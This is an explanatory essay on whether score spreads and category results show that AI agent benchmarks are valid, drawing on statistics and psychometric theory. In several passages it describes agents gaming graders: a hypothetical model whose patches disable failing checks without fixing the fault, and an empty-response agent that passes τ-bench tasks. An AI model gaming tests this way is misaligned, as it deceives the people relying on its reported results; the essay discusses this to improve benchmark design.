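# How Well an Agent Benchmark Separates Models: Score Spread and Category Results as Evidence of Validity

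## What an agent benchmark score is and what it means to separate models

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or changing database records, and uses the results to decide its next step. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for agents, plus a procedure for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, has 500 real issues from public software repositories, and an agent solves an issue by writing a code change that passes the repository's tests. AI companies quote the percentage of tasks solved when they release a model, and customers use these scores to choose between models.

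The designers of a new benchmark have to argue that it works, and the score table is often part of the argument. They point out that the scores are far apart, that the models fall into a clear order, and that different models lead in different task categories. Whether these patterns show that a difference in scores reflects a difference in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure is an open question, and answering it requires looking carefully at where the scores come from.

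### From a task to a percentage

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines most of the vocabulary. A task is a single test with set inputs and success criteria. The agent works in an environment, such as a folder of code, a copy of a website or a customer database. The scaffold, which many authors call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and carries out its tool calls. A run is one attempt at one task. A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. It may be a set of software tests, a check on the final state of the environment, a human expert or another language model. Checking the final state matters because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

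*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a benchmark with all of these parts. It has 555 tasks in customer service, sales and similar business work. Each run starts from a fresh copy of a database of synthetic records. A second language model plays the customer and sees only the agent's replies, not its tool calls. The conversation ends when the simulated customer ends it or when it reaches 30 turns or 20 minutes. The grader then applies the checks that the task declares. These can cover whether the agent made the right calls with the right arguments and in the right order, whether its reply contains the necessary information, whether the records ended up as they should, and whether it touched anything off limits. A single failed check fails the run. In one recorded run, the reply, the actions and their order all passed, but the run failed because the agent had put a $15.50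 checkout through twice, which left the customer's loyalty balance at 310 instead of 155.

Each verdict is a 1 or a 0, and together the verdicts form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task. A model's score is the average of its row. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentBoard* shows such a grid for 13 older models and 867 tasks, with scores ranging from 0.41 for GPT-4 down to 0.02 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The ranking uses only these averages, so it leaves out everything else in the row, including which tasks a model solved.

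Averages from different benchmarks can mean different things, because designers choose how many times to run each task and how to combine the results. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs at every task scores 75% if each task is run once. If each task is run three times, it scores about 42% when all three runs must succeed (written pass^3) and about 98% when one success is enough (pass@3).

### Models and systems

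An agent benchmark scores a model working through a scaffold, and "system" here means that combination. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as prompts, tools and control logic. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) also counts the stopping rule, the grader and the resource budget as part of what a leaderboard row describes. Huang argues that a claim about the model alone needs extra support from the evaluation design, such as several scaffolds for each model and several models for each scaffold.

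A model's label also needs to include its reasoning effort, since most current models can reason for longer or shorter before they act. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two different models, which is the sensible convention.

The scaffold a model runs in has a large effect on its score. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on OfficeEval, which has 200 tasks from a Chinese examination in office software. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 36.6% of the points when it had to write its program in a single call. It earned 53.0% in the Claude Code scaffold, where it could run the program, repair it and use more tools. Scaffolds can also change which model scores higher.

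### Four invented models

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally weighted tasks, of which 50 involve coding, 30 the web and 20 office work. Four models attempt each task once, using the same scaffold.

| Model | Coding (of 50) | Web (of 30) | Office (of 20) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 8 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 18 | 11 | 59 |
| C | 25 | 12 | 8 | 45 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

This table has the features a benchmark designer would want, but A solves only one more task than B overall. The scores are widely spread, with a range of 40 points from A to D and a standard deviation of about 19 points. The models rank in a clear order from A to D. The category leaders also differ, since A solves the most coding tasks and B the most web and office tasks.

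Published tables show a similar pattern. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), 24 models range from 7% to 51% on 750 tool-use tasks. In *Dual Exam* (2026), GPT 6 Astra has the highest overall score of 10 systems but leads only 9 of the 15 categories. On CRM-Agent-Bench, 16 systems span 19.28 points, from 64.32% to 83.60%, but the top eight are within 2.88 points of one another, and three of them tie at 451 tasks each.

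OfficeEval comes closest to the invented case. Its seven models, each limited to a single call, score from 2.8% to 36.6%. The top two, Claude Opus 4.7 at 36.6% and GPT-5.5 at 36.2%, each lead four of the eight skill categories. On single tasks, the gap between the best and worst model reached 100 points, which Lv and colleagues took as confirming "meaningful separation across the full capability spectrum".

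### How much of a score is chance

A's 60 is an estimate. The 100 tasks stand in for a much larger supply of similar tasks that the designers could have written, and a different 100 would have given A a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the textbook calculation. The standard error measures how far a score would typically move from one draw of tasks to the next, and for a pass rate p on n independent tasks it is

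SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A's standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points, either side of A's score, from 50.4 to 69.6. If someone repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain A's true average. B's interval is 49.4 to 68.6, C's is 35.2 to 54.8 and D's is 12.2 to 27.8. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the width of an interval takes four times as many tasks.

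That formula assumes the tasks are independent. Tasks that come in related groups provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. For one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the simple formula gives.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation in scores. One is the choice of tasks. If one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, the second is not reliably better, even if both would give the same answers every time. The other source is variation between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 480 of the 555 CRM-Agent-Bench tasks in each of two rounds, but the result changed on 30 tasks. With one run per task, the standard error above covers both sources. More runs per task reduce only the error from the second. In Miller's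 example, where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, a second run cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The difference between two models' scores has its own standard error. If A and B had faced different tasks, it would be √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points, and A's lead would be 1 point, give or take 13.6. Each model would need roughly 18,500 tasks for the margin of error on a one-point lead to exclude zero. By the same method, A's lead over C is 15 points, give or take 13.7, which just exceeds chance. Two models' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores exceeds chance, as they do for A (50.4 to 69.6) and C (35.2 to 54.8).

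All four models faced the same tasks, so a paired comparison can use the difference between two models' scores on each task. Wang compares this to an exam. A ten-point lead means more when both students sat the same paper, because a student who sat last year's paper may just have had easier questions.

Pairing helps more when two systems solve more of the same tasks. Given the category counts, A and B can have at most 50 solved tasks in common, which leaves 10 that only A solved and 9 that only B solved. Even in this most favourable case, the interval around A's one-point lead is 8.5 points either way. If A solved everything C solved and 15 tasks more, the interval around A's lead over C would shrink from 13.7 points to 7.0 either way, and C would be plainly behind. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified with McNemar's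 test, which needs only the tasks on which two systems disagree. A split of 10 to 9 is consistent with chance, while coin tosses would produce a split of 15 to 0 about six times in 100,000.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference between typical models at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over many runs. A lead can still be too small to detect with pairing. Lv and colleagues ran a paired test on the top two OfficeEval models and found a difference of 0.4 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 4.4.

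Comparing whole rankings requires a rank correlation, such as Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Four models make six pairs, so if a rerun put B ahead of A and changed nothing else, tau would be (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

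*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard before and after a correction for weak tests and found a tau of 0.51. This means that about three in four pairs of systems kept their order, ignoring ties. Spearman's coefficient also measures how well two rankings agree, but it uses rank positions. It ranged from 0.869 to 0.934 between the three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench. Either coefficient can be high even when first place changes. With sixteen systems instead of four, swapping the top two would still leave tau at 0.98.

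### Spread, separation, reliability and validity

The spread in a results table depends heavily on which models it includes. Dropping D from the example cuts the range from 40 points to 15, and adding a model that solves two tasks raises it to 58, but neither change affects whether A is better than B.

A benchmark separates two systems when their scores differ by more than chance would produce. The invented benchmark separates A from C and C from D, but not A from B. Huang adds the condition that the gap reach a stated margin (2 points by default), because a real difference can still be too small to matter.

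Dong and colleagues use separation to sort a ranking into tiers, which are groups of systems that the benchmark does not separate. They go down the ranking and start a new tier whenever a system is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. In the pairwise results above, this rule puts A and B in the first tier, C in the second and D in the third. A benchmark is saturated when the strongest systems all share one tier, which can happen while many tasks remain unsolved. Some designers already prefer separation to spread as a measure of quality. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images, gives the share of model pairs that separate (97.0% of 861) as its main figure and the range of scores as a secondary one.

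Reliability is how closely a score or ranking would repeat if someone drew the tasks, runs or conditions again. Hardy and colleagues express it as the share of variation in scores that is signal, and they stress that what counts as signal depends on the claim. If a model does unusually well with one scaffold, that advantage is signal to a customer who will use that combination, but noise to someone who wants to rank models. Their estimates differ accordingly, from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models, where 1 would be perfect.

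Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended ability. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) divide it into task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the intended ability. Outcome validity means that a pass from the grader indicates that the agent completed the task.

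Whether a wide spread counts as evidence of validity is debatable, but a benchmark can have spread, separation and reliability without being valid. Suppose ten of the 50 coding tasks have weak tests, which accept a patch that disables the failing check without fixing the fault, and only A writes such patches. A could pass the same 40 coding tasks on every rerun. With enough tasks of the same kind, A's lead over B in coding would be far too large to attribute to chance. But A would have repaired only 30 of the 50 programs, the same number as B.

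## Theory: when a spread of scores supports a claim of validity

Model A's fake repairs illustrate a problem that psychologists also have with questionnaires. A questionnaire can spread people out widely, and rank them in the same order each time, while psychologists still disagree about whether anxiety, ambition or a habit of answering "yes" produced the spread. They have argued since the 1950s about how to settle such questions, and their arguments apply to agent benchmarks with few changes.

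### Why a spread can count as evidence

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the term "construct" for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, but that the tester supposes people have and expects to show up in their performance. Coding ability is a construct because we can watch an agent fix a particular bug but can only infer how well it handles bugs in general. Construct validity is the validity of a score as a measure of a construct.

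One kind of evidence they accept is an expected difference between groups. Thurstone and Chave checked their scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who did not go to church, and the two groups scored differently. That did not prove the scale valid, since attending church is not the same as having a favourable attitude to it. But if the groups had scored the same, there would have been serious doubt about the scale's validity.

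A benchmark's score table can support a claim of validity when the scores match a prediction about which models are better. On AgentBoard, GPT-4 scored far higher than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, as anyone who had used both models would have predicted. Equal scores would have required an explanation. An equally large gap between two models that nobody had expectations about would show that the benchmark responds to some difference between them, but not what that difference is.

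Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. Spread matters under this definition too, because differences in the attribute should produce differences in scores. If two models differ greatly in coding ability but get the same score on a coding benchmark, the benchmark is failing to detect that difference.

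The causal definition also shows how spread can mislead. Taller people tend to be heavier, so a bathroom scale would put a crowd in roughly the right order of height, but it would still be measuring weight. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to examine how the attribute affects the score, rather than how it relates to other attributes. For an agent benchmark, that mostly means reading the records of what agents did. Cronbach and Meehl recommend something similar for human tests. If students lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics.

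The two papers disagree about what validity is. Cronbach and Meehl hold that it comes in degrees and rests on a network of laws connecting the construct with things people can observe, while Borsboom and colleagues hold that it depends on what causes the scores. Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Exploring perspectives on validity in conceptual psychometrics*, point out that both treat validity as a criterion of successful measurement, whereas some later critics reject appeals to validity as unscientific folk psychology. A benchmark designer doesn't need to settle the dispute between the two accounts, because both require a reason to think that the intended ability produced the spread.

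### What a spread is made of

A system's score has at least three sources:

score = intended ability + other stable differences + noise

Noise is chance variation from the choice of tasks and from one run to the next. The other stable differences come from traits that consistently raise or lower a system's score but that the designers did not intend to measure. For example, an agent may write its tool calls in a format the scaffold cannot read, or it may stop early on long tasks. The scaffold may also suit one model better than another.

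Scores on human tests can also vary for reasons other than the ability being tested. Cronbach and Meehl describe a spatial ability test on which part of the variation came from a tendency to mark many figures as similar, and a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on whether people preferred "probably true" to "certainly true". If coaching raises a pupil's test score without improving their schoolwork, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if both improve, the test may well be measuring it.

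When the three parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up (the variance is the square of the standard deviation):

Var(score) = Var(ability) + Var(other stable) + Var(noise)

Suppose a 100-task benchmark gives scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. Noise with a standard error of 5 points accounts for 25 of that variance, and the remaining 200 is stable. Suppose also that 80 of the stable variance comes from coding ability and 120 from the formatting of tool calls. The reliability is 200/225, or 0.89, which most people would consider good. Coding ability accounts for 80/225, or 0.36, of the total variance. Cronbach and Meehl say that a numerical estimate of construct validity would be a proportion of this second kind.

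More tasks would not help much, because they would also measure formatting more precisely. With 400 tasks, the noise variance falls to 6.25 and reliability rises to 0.97, but the share of variance from coding ability rises only to 0.39.

In practice nobody knows the 80 and the 120. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough limits on them, using the example of a creativity test. Suppose the tester defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 36% (0.60 squared) is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share, which would lie between 36% and 84%.

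The same calculation works for a coding benchmark and a separate test of tool-call formatting only if the two abilities are independent. Among language models they probably are not, since developers who improve one usually improve the other. The variance of the scores then includes an extra term, twice the covariance of the two parts, which cannot be attributed to either ability from the scores alone. Attributing it requires an intervention, such as repairing malformed tool calls automatically and checking whether the gaps between models shrink.

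### Separating models on the wrong ability

A benchmark can separate models perfectly even if it measures the wrong ability. For example, five models might be equally good at programming, so that each would solve every task if all its tool calls went through. Each task takes ten tool calls, and one malformed call ends the run. If the models differ only in how often they format a call correctly, the benchmark separates them by formatting.

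| Model | Correctly formatted calls | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| V | 99.9% | 99% |
| W | 99% | 90% |
| X | 97% | 74% |
| Y | 95% | 60% |
| Z | 90% | 35% |

The last column is the middle column raised to the tenth power. A small difference in formatting becomes a range of 64 points because each task gives a model ten chances to make a formatting error. With 1,000 tasks, none of the gaps could plausibly be due to chance, and a second test with new tasks would rank the models in the same order. The benchmark therefore does very well on every measure of separation and reliability, even though the models are equal in the ability it is supposed to measure.

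For a company that must use this scaffold, the 64-point spread reflects real differences in usefulness. The spread becomes misleading when someone reads the table as a ranking of the models' programming ability.

Real benchmarks have rewarded the wrong thing in cruder ways. Zhu and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses passed those tasks and scored 38% overall, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%. The three-point lead may be due to chance, but the 38% alone is a problem for validity, since the empty agent could neither look up a booking nor interpret a ticket rule.

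### How much spread chance produces

Suppose ten companies submit the same system to a benchmark under ten different names. The system has an even chance of solving each of the 100 tasks, and all runs are independent. Each entry's score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve differ by 3.08 standard deviations on average, so the ten entries should span about 15 points. The winner would typically score about 58% and the last entry about 42%.

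The expected range grows with the number of entries and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Identical systems | Range in standard errors | Range on 100 tasks | Range on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 2.33 | 11.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 15.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 20 | 3.73 | 18.7 points | 8.4 points |

The range is a poor measure of spread because it uses only two of the scores and because a designer can widen it just by testing more systems.

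Some published score spreads are far too wide for chance to explain. On the 750 tasks of DynamicMCPBench, the scores of 24 identical systems, each with a 50% chance of passing any task, would span about 7 points. The scores of the 24 real models spanned 44 points.

The coin-tossing system is an extreme case. Most real systems solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so their scores vary less between runs. If the chance of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the 100 tasks, the scores of ten identical systems would span about 12.6 points instead of 15.4. The variation was much smaller still on CRM-Agent-Bench, where Gemini 3.8 Flash's results changed so little between rounds that rerunning alone implies a standard error of about 0.7 points. The scores of eight copies of it would span about 2 points, not much less than the 2.88 points spanned by the benchmark's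 top eight systems.

### Whether a valid test needs a spread

Spread is not sufficient for validity, as argued above, and it may not be necessary either. A working thermometer gives the same reading in ten equally warm rooms. Likewise, if ten systems are equally good at booking flights, a valid test of flight booking should give them about the same score.

Education researchers debated this point at length around 1970. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973) reviews the early work. A norm-referenced test compares each person with other test-takers, while a criterion-referenced test compares each person with a standard fixed in advance. Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that variability is irrelevant to a criterion-referenced test. After a good course in basic statistics, every student may rightly pass the final test, and a teacher would be wrong to discard the test for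 failing to separate them.

Their argument also affects how people choose test questions. A question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help rank test-takers, so the usual methods for building norm-referenced tests discard it. In 1966, Cox and Vargas ranked questions both by a conventional index of that kind and by how much the success rate rose from a test before teaching to one after it. Dziuban and Vickery report that the two rankings correlated only weakly, and that relying on the conventional index would have meant discarding some questions that were effective for checking mastery. A benchmark designer who deletes every task that all current models solve runs the same risk. The remaining tasks may rank the models better, but they no longer show whether an agent can do the basic work.

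Hambleton and Novick, in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, favour criterion-referenced tests for deciding whether a student has mastered a skill, and consider comparisons between students largely irrelevant to that decision. But they concede that these tests are less useful for ranking students, because they are not designed to maximise variability and their scores tend to bunch together. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, rejects the claim that a criterion-referenced test can do without variability, arguing that it confuses a sample with a population. Scores may not vary within one class, but Woodson holds that they must vary across the whole population for which the test was designed.

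Woodson's distinction resolves most of the disagreement, at least for benchmarks. A flight-booking benchmark on which every current system scores 98% can still be valid, provided an agent that could not book flights would score much lower. If an agent that returned nothing also scored 98%, the benchmark would not be measuring anything. So a valid benchmark must be able to produce different scores, even if this year's leading systems all score about the same.

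*Comments on criterion-referenced testing* (Livingston, 1980) traces the disagreement in education to two separate ideas, absolute standards and precise descriptions of test content, which researchers emphasised to different degrees. Several of the questions that Popham and Husek raised therefore ended up with more than one answer.

### Ranking and passing a threshold

Hambleton and Novick connect the two kinds of test to two kinds of decision. In a fixed-quota decision, only a set number of candidates can succeed, so their rank order matters. In a quota-free decision, every candidate above the cut-off succeeds. A customer choosing one model to buy makes a fixed-quota decision. A company makes a quota-free decision when it asks whether an agent is reliable enough to handle refunds, as does a laboratory when it asks whether a model can carry out a dangerous cyberattack.

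How useful a table of scores is depends on the decision it informs. The top eight systems on CRM-Agent-Bench all scored above 80%, with little difference between them. These scores do little to help a buyer find the single best system, but they are very useful to a buyer who needs any system that solves at least 75% of such tasks, because even the eighth system's 95% confidence interval lies above 75%.

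A threshold decision can produce a false positive, which passes a system whose true success rate is below the standard, or a false negative, which fails a system whose true rate is above it. Hambleton and Novick choose between passing and failing by comparing the expected losses. If the loss from a false positive is eight times the loss from a false negative, the examiner should pass a system only when the probability that it meets the standard is above 8/9, or about 89%.

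Suppose the refund agent must succeed on 80% of requests, and it solves 83 of 100 test tasks. With no prior view of its success rate, the probability that its true rate is above 80% is about 74%. If accepting an agent that falls short is as bad as rejecting one that meets the requirement, the company should accept this agent. If wrongly accepting is eight times as bad, the company should reject it, and the agent would have needed to solve at least 86 tasks. This calculation doesn't use rival systems' scores. The test needs enough tasks to tell whether this agent's true rate is above 80%.

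A threshold benchmark therefore does not need a spread among the systems tested, but it still needs evidence of validity. Linn's *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* criticises the assumption that a well-defined set of questions automatically makes a criterion-referenced test valid. Random sampling from such a set supports a conclusion about how many questions a person would answer correctly under identical conditions. Concluding that a low scorer lacks the ability requires further evidence. In one of Linn's examples, a test is given by mistake under a tight time limit. The questions are as good as before, but a low score may only mean that the person ran out of time. The same objection applies to an agent benchmark that stops each run after 20 minutes.

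### The known-order test

A designer who does want to rank systems can check the benchmark's ranking against an order established by other means. This is the same method as the comparison of churchgoers and non-churchgoers, usually with more than two groups. The test is useful because the benchmark can fail it. A random ranking has only a one in six chance of putting three systems in the correct order.

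*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. These benchmarks test question answering rather than agents, but the logic is the same. The paper uses size as the known order, assuming that within each of four model families, a model with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is stronger. Three of the families have three models and one has two. When models are ranked by average score, all four families are in order of size. Random rankings would produce this result about once in 432 tries.

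The restriction to one family at a time is sensible because size is a fair guide to strength only when the training is similar. Qwen3 8B averaged 64.3% across the benchmarks, while Qwen2.5 72B, which is nine times as large, averaged 63.4%.

Qian and colleagues then look at single questions, counting an inversion whenever a larger model gets a question wrong and a smaller one from the same family gets it right. They convert the inversion rate r into an alignment score, e^(−12r), which equals 1 when there are no inversions. They also give each benchmark a discriminability score, which rises with the spread of the models' results.

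A benchmark can do well on one score and poorly on the other. ARC, a set of science questions, has an alignment score of 0.87, which corresponds to inversions in about 1% of comparisons, but its discriminability is only 0.11. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, has a higher discriminability of 0.40, but its alignment score is 0.36, which corresponds to inversions in about 9% of comparisons. Qian and colleagues conclude that high discriminability and high alignment "rarely co-occur". This is a little too strong, since AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, is high on both (0.74 and 0.85). Across all 15 benchmarks, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few benchmarks. How widely a benchmark spreads the models is therefore a poor guide to how often its questions put them in the wrong order.

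The alignment score also has flaws. When the larger models answer nearly every question correctly, as some do on ARC, few inversions can occur. Lucky guesses by small models add inversions, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

A more basic weakness is that the known-order test is coarse. Larger models in a family tend to be better at almost everything, including formatting tool calls, so the formatting benchmark with models V to Z would probably pass a test based on size. A pass shows that the benchmark measures something that improves with scale, but narrowing down what that is requires a more specific comparison. For a coding benchmark, the designers could compare a model with a version of itself that had extra training only in programming. Ivens did something similar with students, choosing test questions by how much the results improved after a statistics course.

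### When the known order comes from similar benchmarks

Designers often take the known order from existing benchmarks, which can make the test circular. If a new coding benchmark and an old one both accept patches that disable a failing check, their agreement on the order of models would reflect that shared fault. The same can happen when two benchmarks use the same scaffold, draw their tasks from the same public code, or use the same grader model.

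Qian and colleagues also measured this kind of agreement, by averaging each benchmark's Kendall's tau with the others in its subject. The results conflict with the order by size. SIQA, a test of social reasoning, agrees well with the other reasoning benchmarks (0.73) but has the worst alignment score of the 15 benchmarks (0.23). AIME 2024 has the lowest agreement with the others in its subject (0.52) but the second-best alignment score. A designer who relied on agreement alone would have kept SIQA and doubted AIME. AIME has only 30 questions, so some of its disagreement with the others may be noise.

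Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that the measure used to check a test is sometimes no better than the test itself. Their example is a test of rigidity that psychologists want to check against psychiatrists' ratings. A psychiatrist might rate a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigid behaviour than the test. If the test and the ratings agree, psychologists can conclude that the two share some common factor, but not that the factor is rigidity.

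A weak standard can be a reasonable place to start. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold. Thermometers proved better than the feeling because different observers got the same reading, melting points hardly varied, and a theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. Intelligence tests were similarly first judged against teachers' opinions of their pupils. A new agent benchmark may also start by agreeing with older ones, as long as its designers then collect evidence that the older ones lack.

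Very close agreement with another measure can also count against a test's validity. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence-test question that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, even though children get better at such questions as they grow, because it would measure little except age. Similarly, if a new benchmark for office work ranks models exactly as a coding benchmark does, it may only be measuring general capability again.

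### What a valid benchmark should predict

Almost any score table looks reasonable when explained afterwards. Cronbach and Meehl insist that the interpretation of a test must lead to predictions that could turn out false. Designers who say that their benchmark's spread reflects differences in a particular ability are committed to at least the following predictions, which they should ideally write down before running any models.

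1. The spread is wider than identical systems would produce, and the pairs of systems that separate keep their order on new runs and on new tasks of the same kind.

2. Systems with an independently known order come out in that order. An agent that does nothing scores close to zero, and a system loses points when someone takes away a tool that the work requires.

3. The gaps survive changes that should not matter. If a programmer repairs malformed tool calls, rewords the instructions or replaces weak tests with stricter ones, the strongest systems remain the strongest. If the gaps collapse, much of the spread came from something else.

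4. Results agree with a different method of measuring the same ability, such as experts inspecting the finished work. They agree less with measures of other abilities. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a supposed test of anxiety had almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which made it fairly safe to reject the idea that it really measured academic ambition.

5. The pattern within a system's results makes sense. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to look for outliers in pilot runs: if agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if an agent succeeds only on hard ones, it may have found a shortcut. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each system, can make this check more precise.

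6. In the records of the runs, the weaker systems fail because they lack the ability. If a coding benchmark ranks one model below another, the lower model's failed runs should mostly contain wrong diagnoses and broken patches, with few timeouts and unreadable tool calls.

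## Benchmark papers: the score hierarchies that designers report

Designers have reported wide score spreads since the first large agent benchmarks. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models on 1,091 tasks in eight environments: a Linux terminal, a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, lateral thinking puzzles, a simulated house, an online shop and ordinary websites. GPT-4 scored 4.01 overall, the highest of any model, and the weakest model scored 0.03. The eight commercial models averaged 2.15, while the 19 open models, which anyone could download, averaged 0.51. The team lacked the computing power to run open models above 70 billion parameters, so this gap probably reflects model size as well as training quality.

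The overall score is an unusual kind of average. The average model scored 30.7 in the online shop but only 3.5 on the puzzles, and a plain average would have let the shop drown out the puzzles. So the paper first divides each score by the average for that environment:

overall score = mean over the eight environments of (model's score ÷ average score of all 27 models)

One extra point on the puzzles therefore adds almost nine times as much to the overall score as one extra point on the shopping task. Vicuna 13B, a small open model, got about 31% of its overall score of 0.93 from 50 puzzles, on which it scored only 8.0.

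The formula also makes the scores depend on which models took part. It sets the group's average score to 1, so GPT-4's 4.01 means it did about four times as well as the average of this group. If the weights came from the eight commercial models alone, GPT-4 would score about 1.83 with the same answers. Liu and colleagues fixed the weights for later users, which keeps later scores comparable, but those scores still depend on the 2023 group.

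Part of the spread may also come from formatting. In the database environment, 53.3% of runs ended because the model's reply broke the required format, and the scaffold allowed no second try. In the simulated house, 64.1% ended because the model chose an action that was not on the list. The paper counts both as failures to follow instructions, which is a reasonable thing to expect of an agent to do. But the small open models probably account for most of these failures, and if so, a more lenient scaffold would have shown a smaller gap.

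### The full range and the first five places

Recent designers make stronger claims about their score spreads. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on 324 planning puzzles, in which an agent uses tools to fill gaps in a timetable or shopping plan. They conclude that the benchmark has "strong discriminability and reliably reflects model capability across architectures and scales".

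In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks written from scratch for real software projects. VentureBeat reported that scores for the same models span 70 points on DeepSWE but only 30 on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. Serena Ge, a co-author, wrote that top models look close on public leaderboards and that "DeepSWE shows where they actually diverge".

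Other designers emphasise difficulty. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected professional work from more than 250 experts, such as programming a milling machine or reviewing chest X-rays. They describe the benchmark as far from saturated. SpatialBench-Long, introduced in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), requires agents to draw scientific conclusions from data on where genes are active in a tissue.

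The table compares these four suites with OfficeEval, the office software test described earlier. Scores are percentages, and the last three columns give differences in percentage points. VentureBeat's report doesn't give the number of systems or the median for DeepSWE.

| Benchmark | Systems | Tasks | Top | Median | Bottom | First to second | First to last | First to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
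| AgentCE-Bench | 13 | 324 | 84.9 | 46.9 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 84.3 | 26.3 |
| DeepSWE, at launch | – | 113 | 70 | – | 0 | 14 | 70 | 42 |
| OfficeEval, single call | 7 | 200 | 36.6 | 9.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 29 | 152 | 24.0 | 14.1 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 19.7 | 3.3 |
| SpatialBench-Long | 15 | 24 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the AgentCE-Bench range comes from weak models. Its lowest scorer has 0.8 billion parameters and solved two tasks. Leaving out the bottom three models cuts the range from 84 points to 49, and the top five span 26. On Agents' Last Exam, the range shrinks from about 20 points to 3. OfficeEval is the exception. Its big drop, from 36.2% to 16.3%, comes right after its top two models.

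A benchmark can also have a wide score range but a near tie for first place. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes ITBench-AA, which tests how well models diagnose 59 computer system failures. The article reports a spread of over 40 points, but the lowest score, 0.6%, came from Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024. The top two models scored 46.7% and 45.8%, a difference of about half of one diagnosis.

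The same article gives DeepSWE scores of 70% for GPT-5.5, 58% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% for Gemini 3 Flash, and calls this a 65-point spread across "the three leading models". Gemini 3 Flash is a small model that ranks well below third. GPT-5.4 had already scored 56% at launch and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 54%, so the top three models span 14 points, from 70% to 56%.

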